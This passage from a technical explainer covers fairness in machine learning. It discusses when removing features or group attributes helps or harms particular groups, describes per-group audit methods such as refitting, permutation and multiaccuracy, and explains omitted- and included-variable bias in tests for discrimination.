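|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

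Khani and Liang also derived a general condition. Let w be the coefficient that the model gives to s. Part of s and part of y come from variation in the features that the training data do not contain. Within a group, let P be the average square of that part of s, and let Q be the average product of that part of s and that part of y. Keeping s changes the group's squared error by

w²P − 2wQ.

For people like the one in the table's top row, w = 1, P = 4 and Q = 4, so keeping s lowers their squared error by 4. For people like the one in the bottom row, Q = −4, so keeping s raises their squared error by 12. Even if the training data is balanced so that s and y are unrelated, removing s may still not help, because P and Q also depend on the other features.

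One experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Researchers trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with and without a spurious feature that recorded whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
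| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

The model with the earrings feature is wrong about two-thirds of the people who wear earrings but no lipstick, because it treats earrings as a sign of lipstick. Removing the feature raises accuracy for them by 26 percentage points but lowers it by 11 points for people who wear both earrings and lipstick. Keeping the feature therefore gives higher overall accuracy, but removing it helps the worst-off group. Because the groups are partly defined by the outcome, an analyst couldn't use them to choose a model for each person in advance.

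Khani and Liang also removed 17 identity terms from a model that detects abusive comments, which lowered its overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The share of abusive comments detected had differed by up to 70.1 percentage points between terms, and after the removal it differed by up to 28.4 points. Among comments containing "gay", the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged fell by 19 points, which would help people who write about being gay, but the share of abusive ones detected also fell by 40 points.

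Removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick model that also used earrings, accuracy for people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Clarke similarly objects to adding only some of the missing controls, because fixing part of a problem can make the rest worse.

These effects should shrink as the training data grow and cover more combinations of features. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the difference in accuracy between models with and without the spurious feature narrowed with more training records.

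When labelled data are scarce but unlabelled data are plentiful, Khani and Liang recommend self-training:

1. Train a model with the spurious feature on the labelled records.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of many unlabelled records.
3. Train a second model, without the spurious feature, on both the true labels and the predicted ones.

In the two-feature example, the second model would learn to predict 2z₁ + αz₂ from z₁ and z₂. Khani and Liang proved that in such linear cases it makes the same predictions as the first model, so it should make the same errors for each group. On CelebA it did better than that, with overall accuracy almost as high as with the earrings feature and accuracy for people who wore only earrings almost as high as without it. On abusive comments, self-training raised accuracy only from 89.0% to 89.6%, perhaps because some of the labels were themselves biased.

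### When the labels are wrong

More data does not help if the labels are systematically wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs but used the cost of care as a measure of need. The algorithm favoured white patients, so fewer Black patients received the support they needed.

Extra features can help a model reproduce errors in one group's recorded outcomes. Suppose those outcomes are 10 points too low. As in Žliobaitė's salary example, a model without the group attribute reproduces a share of this error equal to R², which measures how well the other features predict group membership. If R² is 15%, the model adds 1.5 points to the gap between the groups. With enough features to raise R² to 90%, it adds 9 points. These features also seem to improve accuracy, because the test labels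 contain the same error.

A feature that is itself a product of discrimination can also hide discrimination from an audit, a problem known as included-variable bias.

A model trained on data produced by prejudiced people is not always prejudiced in the same direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) showed this for data on police searches, where the records show whether someone was carrying contraband only for people whom officers searched.

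Suppose half the Black pedestrians with a given set of recorded features look nervous. Of the nervous ones, 30% carry contraband, compared with 10% of the others, so the overall rate is 20%. Officers notice who looks nervous but do not record it. Unprejudiced officers search anyone with more than a 25% chance of carrying contraband, so they search only the nervous pedestrians. Prejudiced officers search Black pedestrians with more than a 5% chance, so they search all of them. The table shows what a model would predict for Black pedestrians with these features.

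| What the model learns to predict | Data from unprejudiced officers | Data from prejudiced officers |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 30% | 20% |
| Whether officers search someone | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting everyone not searched as having none | 15% | 20% |

In the first row, prejudice lowers the prediction for Black pedestrians, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. Prejudiced officers search Black pedestrians less selectively, so a smaller share of those they search have contraband. If white pedestrians behave the same way but officers search only the nervous ones, the model predicts a 30% chance of contraband for white pedestrians and 20% for Black pedestrians.

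The same can happen in hiring. If a prejudiced manager hires only the strongest Black applicants, a model trained on employees' performance overestimates how productive other Black applicants would be.

In the other two rows, prejudice raises the prediction because it changes the label itself. The healthcare algorithm had a similar problem, since its label did not measure what its designers wanted to know.

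Rambachan and Roth confirmed these patterns in simulations based on New York's stop-and-frisk programme, using data on more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and varied the simulated level of prejudice. As prejudice increased, a model trained to predict contraband among searched pedestrians put fewer Black people in the half with the highest predicted risk, while models trained on the other two labels put more.

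They did not vary the number of features, but their theory suggests that the effect of extra features depends on the label. If officers recorded who looked nervous, a model that predicts contraband among searched pedestrians could estimate the risk for nervous and calm people separately. Prejudice in the decision to search would then no longer distort those estimates. But a model that predicts who gets searched would use the same feature to copy the officers' decisions more exactly.

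All of this assumes that officers record contraband correctly. If they plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore it on white ones, the first label is biased too. Leaving out race does not reliably solve the problem. If the other features reveal race completely, the results stay the same, and if they reveal it only partly, prejudice can either widen or narrow the gap between groups.

### Tests of feature selection and fairness

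Early experiments supported keeping more features. Zhang and Harman found in 2021 that adding features could make models fairer, while adding records had no effect, according to *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Biswas and Rajan found that selecting a subset of features often made models less fair, though the effect depended on the selection method.

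Monjezi and colleagues tested this advice on six datasets about income, reoffending, bank marketing, law school, secondary school and heart disease. They tried three selection methods and, separately, removing only the group attribute. They measured the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap between two groups' true-positive rates.

Monjezi and colleagues first used the original data, then looked for similar datasets in which the same practice had a different effect. To create these, they used algorithms that infer a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The data often don't determine which way an arrow in the graph points. In the Adult dataset, which contains census data on income, the arrow might point from gender to occupation or from occupation to gender. They generated new records from different versions of each graph and searched for the versions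 in which the practice's effect differed most.

The table shows how each practice changed the equal opportunity difference. The results for generated data are for logistic regression.

| Practice | Original data: datasets where the gap grew / shrank / stayed the same | Generated data: largest increase | Generated data: largest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed number of top-ranked features (at least half) | 4 / 1 / 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
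| Keep features that pass a 5% significance test | 2 / 0 / 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Keep the top-ranked 10% of features | 4 / 1 / 1 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Remove only the group attribute | 1 / 5 / 0 | none | 0.55 |

On the original data, feature selection widened the gap more often than it narrowed it, which is consistent with the earlier studies. But the changes were no larger than 0.05, and removing the group attribute narrowed the gap in five of the six datasets. These results favour keeping ordinary features but not the group attribute, at least by this measure.

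On the generated data, the method that kept only the top 10% of features had by far the most variable effects. The datasets have between 4 and 17 features, so this method usually leaves only one or two. The significance test was the most stable, probably because it often deletes very little. In a dataset the size of Adult (48,842 records), a feature passes the test if its correlation with the outcome is at least about 0.01. The heart data have only 297 records, so a feature needs a correlation of about 0.11. On those data, the test's effects ranged from an increase of 0.10 to a decrease of 0.14.

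Removing the group attribute could make a model fairer or less fair, depending on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. In the Adult data, Monjezi and colleagues report that dropping gender lowered the equal opportunity difference by 0.13 under one causal graph and raised it by 0.09 under an equivalent one. The exact sizes are uncertain because their results table gives different figures, with decreases of 0.01 and 0.47 for logistic regression, and a decrease of 0.06 and an increase of 0.06 for decision trees.

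Dropping other features at random also had mixed effects on the Adult data. Under one graph, dropping working hours and marital status raised the equal opportunity difference by 0.15, while dropping education, relationship and age lowered it by up to 0.13. Under an equivalent graph, every removal lowered it.

A model can have a smaller gap between groups and still be worse. In the generated bank data, removing age reduced the equal opportunity difference by as much as 0.36, but the F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies positive cases on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.84. A model that approves almost nobody has a low true-positive rate in every group, so the gap between groups is small even though the model is nearly useless.

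None of the practices had consistent effects when Monjezi and colleagues also changed the share of people with a positive outcome, as happens when incomes rise. Dropping gender from the Adult data could then raise the equal opportunity difference by 0.24 or lower it by 0.26.

The search was designed to find the most extreme disagreements, so it does not show how often each practice would fail in real use. The generated data also depend on linear models and on the assumption that no hidden variable influences several of the recorded ones. Leaving out such a variable could lead the algorithms to infer the wrong causal graph.

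## Finding which features carry signal for which group

No rule about keeping or deleting features makes every model fairer, so an analyst must measure what a feature contributes to each group. In the exam example, bus reliability (w) affects the results of the 50 students in group B, who travel by bus, but not those of the 450 in group A, who walk. A filter that used pooled data dropped w. This makes the example a useful test of audit methods, since a good one should reveal the mistake.

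### Three questions about a feature

An analyst who asks whether a feature is important to a group may mean any of these:

- Does the feature predict the outcome within the group when used alone?
- Does it improve predictions within the group when the model already has the other features?
- Does a particular model use it for that group?

How well a feature predicts an outcome alone can differ from how much it adds to a model that has other features. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes". Neither feature helps predict the outcome alone, but together they predict it perfectly. Conversely, a noisy copy of a feature may predict the outcome well but add nothing if the model already has the original.

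In group B, bus reliability predicts exam results both alone and alongside the entrance score, but the university's model can't use it because the column was removed. A method that examines only the finished model would show no importance for bus reliability in any group. To measure its importance, the analyst first has to restore the column from the raw data.

Methods for answering different questions can rank features differently. Ewald and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bike rentals from 12 features, and two popular methods ranked the most important ones in different orders. The researchers cite a study in which practitioners mostly chose between such methods for superficial reasons, like how recent a method was or whether its results matched their intuition.

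### Refitting without the feature

The most direct way to measure a feature's signal is to train the model with and without it. Researchers call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. To do it by group, an analyst can:

1. Restore any deleted columns and set aside test data with enough people from each group.
2. Train a model on all the features, allowing their effects to differ between groups.
3. Train a second model in the same way, without the feature in question.
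4. For each person in the test data, subtract the first model's squared error from the second model's.
5. Average these differences within each group.

In symbols, the signal of feature j in group g is

(1/n_g) × Σ [L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))],

where the sum covers the n_g people tested in the group, f is the model with the feature, f₋ⱼ is the model without it and L is the measure of error. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the same formula for a whole test set. The idea also works with other measures, such as accuracy. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) describes a general framework by Williamson and colleagues, which defines a feature's importance as the loss in predictive performance when the best possible model has to do without it.

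*xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for measuring feature importance, notes that refitting takes a lot of computing if there are many features or the model is slow to train. Leave-one-covariate-in needs less computing. It trains a model on each feature alone and compares it with a model that has no features, so it misses features that are useful only in combination.

### A worked audit

Suppose the university adds bus reliability back to the model and tests it on all 500 students using cross-validation, which splits the students into several parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. The table shows the expected reduction in average squared error, with a typical 95% confidence interval in brackets. These figures are for normally distributed w and noise, and leave out the small errors in the estimated coefficients.

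| Students tested | Gain from w with one coefficient for everyone | Gain from w with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) |
| Group A (450) | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) | 0.00 |
| Group B (50) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) | 1.00 (0.30 to 1.70) |
| Group B if it had only 15 students | 0.19 (0.00 to 0.38) | 1.00 (−0.36 to 2.36) |

With an interaction, bus reliability lowers the squared error in B from 2.00 to 1.00, but the pooled error by only 0.10. Without the interaction, the pooled gain is 0.01, with an interval that includes zero. An analyst who looked only at that result would probably delete the column again.

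The intervals for B are wide because the gain varies a lot between students. For a student in B, the gain equals w² + 2we, where e is the noise in that student's result. It has an average of 1 and a variance of 6, so the standard error is √(6/n), or 0.35 with 50 students and 0.63 with 15. With 15 students, the interval includes zero even though w is just as useful to them. A result like this is a reason to collect more data rather than delete the feature.

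The analyst can also test the interaction directly by regressing exam results on the entrance score, bus reliability, group, and the product of bus reliability and group. The product's coefficient is the difference between the two groups' effects. It averages 1, with a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/450), or about 0.15, so the t-statistic is about 6.7. With only 15 students in B, the t-statistic would still be about 3.8.

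This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of squared errors, where the gain is 2.9 standard errors from zero with 50 students and 1.6 with 15. The regression is more powerful because it assumes bus reliability has a linear effect, whereas refitting works with any kind of model. With a small group, it makes sense to use the regression to judge whether a feature matters and refitting to estimate how much it improves predictions.

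The models fitted in cross-validation share most of their training data, so their errors are not fully independent and simple confidence intervals may be too narrow. *xplainfi* offers a corrected t-test but notes that researchers have not explicitly studied how well it works for leave-one-covariate-out.

### Scrambling the feature instead

Permutation methods avoid refitting the model. The analyst shuffles one column of the test data, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures how much the model's error rises. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains that the result describes only that model, while refitting provides information about the learning algorithm more generally.

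Simple shuffling can be misleading when features are correlated, because it creates combinations of values that never occur in the data. Ewald and colleagues consider a model that predicts x₁ − x₂, where the two features are always identical and neither has anything to do with the outcome. The model always predicts zero, and its average squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, so x₁ looks important although it doesn't help predict the outcome.

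Conditional permutation replaces a value only with one that would be plausible given the person's other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a simple way to do this, which an analyst can adapt to groups:

1. Regress the feature on all the other features, including the group attribute.
2. For each person, add the residual of a randomly chosen member of the same group to the value that the regression predicts.
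3. Put the new values into the model and measure how much the error rises in each group.

Drawing residuals from the same group matters if the feature varies more in one group than in another. The method also assumes that the residuals are otherwise independent of the other features.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) shows that conditional permutation can identify a useless feature if either the model of the outcome or the model of the feature is accurate, even if the other is not.

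Scores from conditional permutation are not directly comparable with those from refitting. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) note in *LUCID* that, with squared error and the best possible models, conditional permutation gives exactly twice the score of refitting on average. This is because permutation replaces the correct value with an incorrect one, while refitting only removes it. In group B, permuting bus reliability in the model with an interaction raises the squared error from 1.00 to 3.00, a score of 2.00 compared with 1.00 for refitting.

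A feature's permutation score also depends on how well the model uses the feature. In the additive model, which gives w a coefficient of 0.1 for everyone, permuting w raises B's error by only 0.20. The score is low because the model lacks an interaction. With one, w could reduce the error by 1.00.

### Searching the residuals for patterns

Refitting requires the analyst to choose a feature to test. An analyst who doesn't know which one to choose can instead train a second model to predict the first model's residuals. If the second model succeeds on new data, the first model has missed some signal.

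Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed a formal version of this test. They take a collection of functions c(x), with values between −1 and 1, that describe subgroups or other patterns. A model f is multiaccurate if every function in the collection satisfies

average of c(x) × (f(x) − y) ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the left side is the group's share of the population times its average over-prediction. Using −1 instead of 1 tests for under-prediction. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore limits the average error to 0.1 in a group that makes up 10% of the population, but to 0.5 in a group of 2%. Protecting small groups requires a smaller tolerance, and more data to check it.

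The audit has four steps:

1. Collect labelled records that the first model did not use in training.
2. Train a simple model, such as a ridge regression or a small decision tree, to predict the residuals.
3. Check on further records whether the predicted residuals are related to the actual ones.
4. If they are, correct the first model's predictions accordingly and repeat the audit.

In the exam example, the average residual is zero in both groups, but the individual residuals in B still depend on bus reliability. A decision tree could find this pattern by splitting the students first by group and then by bus reliability, but only if the analyst gives it the deleted column, w. Without w, no audit could predict the direction of any student's error.

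Kim and colleagues tested their method on 40,000 people from UK Biobank. They used 60 real features but simulated the disease outcomes, with a different relationship between features and disease for younger men, older men, younger women and older women. A neural network misclassified 36.8% of older women, who were 15% of the sample, and 18.9% of people overall. After an audit and correction using 4,000 other people, these error rates fell to 26.5% and 16.0%. The audit did not use age or sex. Training a separate model for each group on the same 4,000 people did not help older women, whose error rate was 37.6%.

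Another experiment corrected a model that classified faces as male or female. With 855 labelled photographs for the audit, the correction cut the error rate for dark-skinned women from 39.8% to 12.5% but raised the rate for men from 0.4% to 1.8%. On a larger set of photographs, the rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, while the rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it allows a group's error rate to reach three times its original value plus a small margin.

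The audit worked best with a general-purpose numerical description of each photograph. When it used the classifier's own internal features, the final error rate for dark-skinned women was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the network layer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the classifier's features contain less information about skin colour. An audit can therefore benefit from information that the model does not use. The audit also has to be simple enough to learn from a small sample, so it may miss complicated patterns.

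### Does the group still matter, given the features?

An analyst can also ask whether the features account for the differences between groups. Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing a person's group would reveal about the outcome when the features are already known. For outcome Y, group G and features X, the formula is

I(Y; G | X) = average of log [p(g, y | x) / (p(g | x) × p(y | x))].

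It is zero if group and outcome are independent among people with the same features, and positive otherwise.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) presents a machine-learning method for estimating how strongly group and outcome remain related after accounting for a set of features. The method first fits a model that predicts group and outcome together, then adjusts the model's probabilities to correct most of the bias that its errors would cause. In a simulation, some features affected both group membership and the outcome, while others affected only the outcome. The true value of the remaining relationship was zero only when the analysis included all the features that affected both. A feature that predicts the outcome well therefore may not explain a group difference.

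In census data, men's average predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 was 18 percentage points higher than women's. But the conditional mutual information between sex and income was only 0.0008 (95% interval 0.0003 to 0.0014), out of a maximum of 0.69 for a yes-or-no outcome. In data on law students, the conditional mutual information between race and passing the bar exam was 0.0001 (interval −0.0002 to 0.0005).

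These tiny values do not show that the features are complete or fair, because the measure is also close to zero when the features reveal almost everyone's group and the group attribute therefore adds little. The interval for law students cannot prove independence either, because the usual formula for it fails when the true value is exactly zero.

Conditional mutual information between group and results can mislead an analyst who is deciding whether to restore a feature. In the exam example, adding bus reliability increases it, because a student's group then indicates whether bus reliability matters for that student. The increase is a sign that the model needs an interaction between group and bus reliability, but an analyst looking for the lowest value would leave bus reliability out.

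A different version of the formula avoids this problem. It measures how much information the feature, rather than the group, provides about the outcome within each group. For bus reliability, given the entrance score, this is ½ log 2, or about 0.35, in group B and zero in group A.

### Searching for groups where a feature matters

So far, the analyst has known which groups to compare. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) instead search for subgroups in which a feature is unusually important or unimportant. They cite Cynthia Dwork's example, in which talented students in the majority study finance while those in a minority study mathematics. Selecting finance students finds most of the talented people but misses those in the minority.

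Chang and colleagues define the average feature importance disparity as

|average importance of the feature in the subgroup − its average importance for everyone|.

They calculate feature importance with existing methods such as SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. Subgroups can combine several protected characteristics, so there are too many to check one by one. Their algorithm instead searches for the largest disparity in importance among subgroups within a chosen range of sizes, such as 5% to 10% of the data.

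In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the number of previous convictions was much more important in a subgroup defined largely by being a Native American or African American man, which made up about 9% of the training data. Training a separate model for this subgroup reduced the false-positive rate by 7.5% and raised accuracy by 7%. Removing previous convictions from the original model also reduced the disparity somewhat, but made predictions noticeably worse. Chang and colleagues suggest investigating whether the police treat these men differently, since that could distort both the feature and the outcome.

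The search covered four datasets and several measures of importance. In about half the cases, combining characteristics revealed a larger disparity than looking at one characteristic at a time. Many of the subgroups also differed from the whole population in error rates or calibration, but not always for the worse. A large disparity is therefore a reason to investigate, but Chang and colleagues stress that it does not prove bias.

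The method would have trouble with the exam example. A model without bus reliability gives it no importance in either group, and the additive model gives it the same coefficient in both. Even with an interaction, average SHAP values could hide its importance, because good bus service raises the predictions for some students in B and poor service lowers them for others, so the positive and negative contributions cancel out. A version of the method that compares regression coefficients would work, since the coefficient of w is 1 in B and 0.1 in the pooled data, a disparity of 0.9.

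Newer methods measure a feature's importance for individuals. Wang and colleagues found that the importance of temperature for predicting bike rentals changed considerably over the day, which a single average had hidden. Their score for a person is the average squared change in the prediction when plausible values of the feature replace the person's own. In the exam model with an interaction, the score is zero for everyone in A and 1 + w² for a student in B whose bus service is w standard deviations from average. That gives 1 for a student in B with average service and 5 for one whose service is two standard deviations from average.

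*Regional Explanations* (2026) divides people into groups with similar leave-one-covariate-out scores and gives everyone the average score of their group. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) repeatedly splits the data to find subgroups in which a model performs unusually well or badly. In the exam example, such a tree could show that errors are larger for students who travel by bus, even if bus reliability is missing, but it would not show which feature could reduce those errors.

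*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) takes a gap between two groups, such as a difference in their rates of positive predictions, and divides it among the features that contribute to it. But a feature can contribute nothing to the gap and still be essential for accurate predictions. Bus reliability, for example, has the same average in both groups, so it causes no gap in their average predictions.

### How an audit can mislead

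When features are correlated, each can look unimportant because another can take its place. Suppose the university also records delays at students' nearest stops, which correlate at 0.9 with bus reliability and have no separate effect on results. Removing bus reliability alone then raises the squared error in B by only 0.19, and removing delays alone does not raise it, but removing both raises it by 1.00. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that both refitting and conditional permutation gave features lower scores as the correlation between them increased.

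Testing correlated features together helps if the analyst chooses the sets well. In simulations for *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026), three sets of features had 25 features in common, and removing any one set gave exactly the same importance score. The scores therefore showed that the sets contained useful information, but not what each contributed.

A feature can have a large score without causing the outcome. Bus reliability might predict results only because poorer neighbourhoods have worse buses. The university could still use it for prediction, but improving the bus service might not improve anyone's results. A feature with a score of zero may still affect the outcome. Ewald and colleagues point out that a feature may affect how widely outcomes vary without affecting their average, and such a feature does not help a model minimise squared error.

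Testing many features in many groups produces false discoveries, just as selecting features separately for each group does. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests prevents most of them, but with 100 features and five groups, a result must be about 3.9 standard errors from zero to count as significant. The interaction test for bus reliability would pass with 50 students in B but narrowly fail with 15, and the comparison of squared errors would fail in both cases. Another solution is to confirm promising results on new data, as Chang and colleagues did by measuring disparities on a separate test set. This is difficult with small groups. If their Student dataset is the file of 649 Portuguese pupils that Khani and Liang used, a subgroup with 1% of the pupils would have only about three in the test half.

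Explanations of individual predictions may also be less accurate for one group. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, studied LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single prediction with a simple linear one. They compared two groups on fidelity, the share of cases in which the simple model makes the same prediction as the original.

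In simulations with 20,000 records, leaving out a variable with a strong effect on the outcome widened a neural network's fidelity gap from 0.09 to 1.55 percentage points. When the variable had a weaker effect, the gap grew only from 0.13 to 0.27 points. For logistic regression, the gap was less than 0.1 points in all these cases, probably because a linear explanation suits a nearly linear model.

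The result was the opposite in real census data on income, where leaving out nationality reduced the neural network's gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points. Leaving out a variable therefore does not always make explanations less equal.

The fidelity gap was much larger in simulations where a feature had different effects in the two groups, as bus reliability does. When this difference was large, the neural network's fidelity gap was 27.6 points without the group attribute and 5.9 points with it. An analyst who relied on LIME could get the least reliable explanations when a feature's effect differs most between groups. Comparing actual errors with and without a feature avoids this problem because it doesn't require explaining the model.

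When Mhasawade and colleagues trained neural networks without the group attribute, the gap in explanations between groups was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. By contrast, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites research that attributes unequal explanations partly to minorities having too few records.

### Too few features or too few records

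If an audit finds large errors in one group, the analyst needs to know whether the model lacks useful features or has too little data to learn from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's expected error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias, in this formula, is the extra error that remains after averaging over many training samples, because the model is too simple or otherwise unsuitable. Variance is the error caused by the model changing from one training sample to another. The gap in error between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

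In the exam example, the parts for group B are as follows:

| Model | Noise | Bias | Variance | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without bus reliability | 2.00 | 0 | less than 0.01 | Restoring the feature |
| With bus reliability, same coefficient for everyone | 1.00 | 0.81 | less than 0.01 | Adding an interaction |
| With bus reliability and an interaction | 1.00 | 0 | about 0.02 | More students, but only slightly |

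Recruiting a million more students would not help the model in the top row, because the noise would still be 2.00 in B and 1.00 in A. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without additional information can equalise their expected errors only by making avoidable errors. A method that forces equal errors without adding a feature would therefore have to worsen predictions for A.

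A learning curve can help to separate these problems. The analyst trains the model on increasingly large samples, measures each group's error and fits the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training records. The first part shrinks as the sample grows. The constant δ is what would remain with unlimited data, so a difference in δ between groups calls for better features or a more suitable model.

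Chen and colleagues tried this on census data, using a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data, the false-negative rates would still differ by about 4 percentage points and the false-positive rates by about 8.

Chen and colleagues then looked for groups for which the existing features might be inadequate. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model failed to identify 41.2% of high-income women but only 15.7% of high-income men. In other occupations, the rates were 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. They suggest recording managerial jobs in more detail, since the existing features may explain men's salaries in these jobs better than women's. They did not collect this information, so their experiment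 does not show whether it would help.

Similar differences appeared in clinical notes from 25,879 intensive-care patients. Black and Hispanic patients died in hospital at almost the same rate (10.9% and 10.3%), but the model's error rates for them were very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More data narrowed some of the gaps, but Chen and colleagues also suggest considering additional features for patients like these.

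In a third dataset, a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews had an average squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The learning curves suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender could be enough to eliminate the gap.

These diagnoses can be uncertain because noise is difficult to measure directly. In the census data, one method put the lowest possible error rate for men between 0.1% and 4%, while another put it between 10% and 19%, though both gave higher values for men than for women. Estimating δ from learning curves is also uncertain because it requires extrapolating far beyond the available data. If a deleted feature is still in the raw data, restoring it and refitting the model is a more reliable test than estimating how much noise its absence causes.

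## Omitted variables in tests for discrimination

Auditors also look for discrimination in past decisions by people or models, such as loan approvals and police searches. A common method is to regress those decisions on the group attribute and some controls, then treat the group attribute's coefficient as the amount of discrimination. The auditor can bias this coefficient by omitting a variable that belongs in the regression or by including a control that should have been left out.

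### Too few controls

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B. Loan officers approve 90% of applicants with a clean payment history and 40% of those who have missed payments, regardless of group. In group A, 80% of applicants have a clean history, and in group B, 60% do. The bank therefore approves 80% of applicants from A and 70% of those from B.

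If the auditor's data lack payment history, the regression gives membership in B a coefficient of −0.10, which looks like discrimination. The coefficient is entirely omitted-variable bias, because a clean history raises the chance of approval by 0.5 and the share of applicants with one is 0.2 lower in B, and 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.10. With payment history in the regression, the coefficient is zero.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call omitted-variable bias "the rule rather than the exception" in tests for discrimination. Auditors can rarely record everything a decision-maker saw, and most of what they miss is at least weakly correlated with group. The bias can also hide discrimination. If applicants from group B had better payment histories, loan officers could hold them to a stricter standard and still approve both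 groups equally often.

### Too many controls

A kitchen-sink regression, which controls for everything in the data to address omitted-variable bias, can hide a real disparity. The legal scholar Ian Ayres pointed out this problem and named it included-variable bias. It arises when a control is correlated with group but has little to do with the purpose of the decision.

Ayres's example was *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which left few Black employees eligible. The Court found no intent to discriminate, but held the rule unlawful because a diploma had little relation to job performance. Controlling for diplomas in a regression would shrink the estimated racial gap in promotions, even though the diploma rule caused the gap.

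Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a simple model of the case in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Half the employees are Black and half are white, and half of all employees have a diploma. Experience is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to race or diplomas. The company never promotes employees without a diploma, and promotes those who have one with a probability equal to their experience.

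Suppose the correlation between being Black and having a diploma is −0.4, so that 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have one. The company then promotes 15% of Black employees and 35% of white employees.

| Controls in the regression | Coefficient on being Black |
|---|---|
| Experience, diploma and their interaction | 0 |
| Experience only | −0.20 |

In general, the second coefficient is half the correlation between race and diplomas. The first regression correctly shows no disparate treatment, because the company treats Black and white employees with the same diploma and experience alike. But that regression cannot detect the disparate impact of the rule itself.

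Included-variable bias can hide deliberate discrimination too. American lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would show no discrimination.

Whether a control belongs in the regression is often unclear. A postcode, for example, may be a proxy for race and also contain legitimate information about a house's value. The choice of controls can decide a lawsuit. Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats* describes lending data in which removing the disputed controls increased the estimated effect of being Hispanic more than fourfold and raised its t-statistic from 1.54, which is not significant, to 7.62. Ayres suggested keeping such controls but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues object that a specific cap is hard to work out and defend.

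The economist Gary Becker proposed avoiding controls by comparing the outcomes of decisions. If borrowers from B repay their loans more often than borrowers from A, the bank may be holding B to a higher standard. But this outcome test can also mislead. Suppose applicants from A have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and applicants from B have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that approves everyone with a chance above 90% applies the same standard to both groups, yet 99% of its borrowers from B repay and only 95% of those from A.

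### Adjusting for risk

Jung and colleagues developed a method called risk-adjusted regression, which compares people who are equally suitable for a decision given its purpose. For police frisks, which are pat-downs for weapons, it works as follows:

1. Estimate each person's risk, meaning the probability that a frisk would find a weapon, from everything recorded before the frisk, including race. The model learns from people whom officers frisked, because only their results are known.
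2. Regress the decision to frisk on race and estimated risk, without the other controls.
3. Calculate how far the result could change if risk also depends on something that nobody recorded.

The second step uses a logistic regression,

log-odds of a frisk = θ + h(risk),

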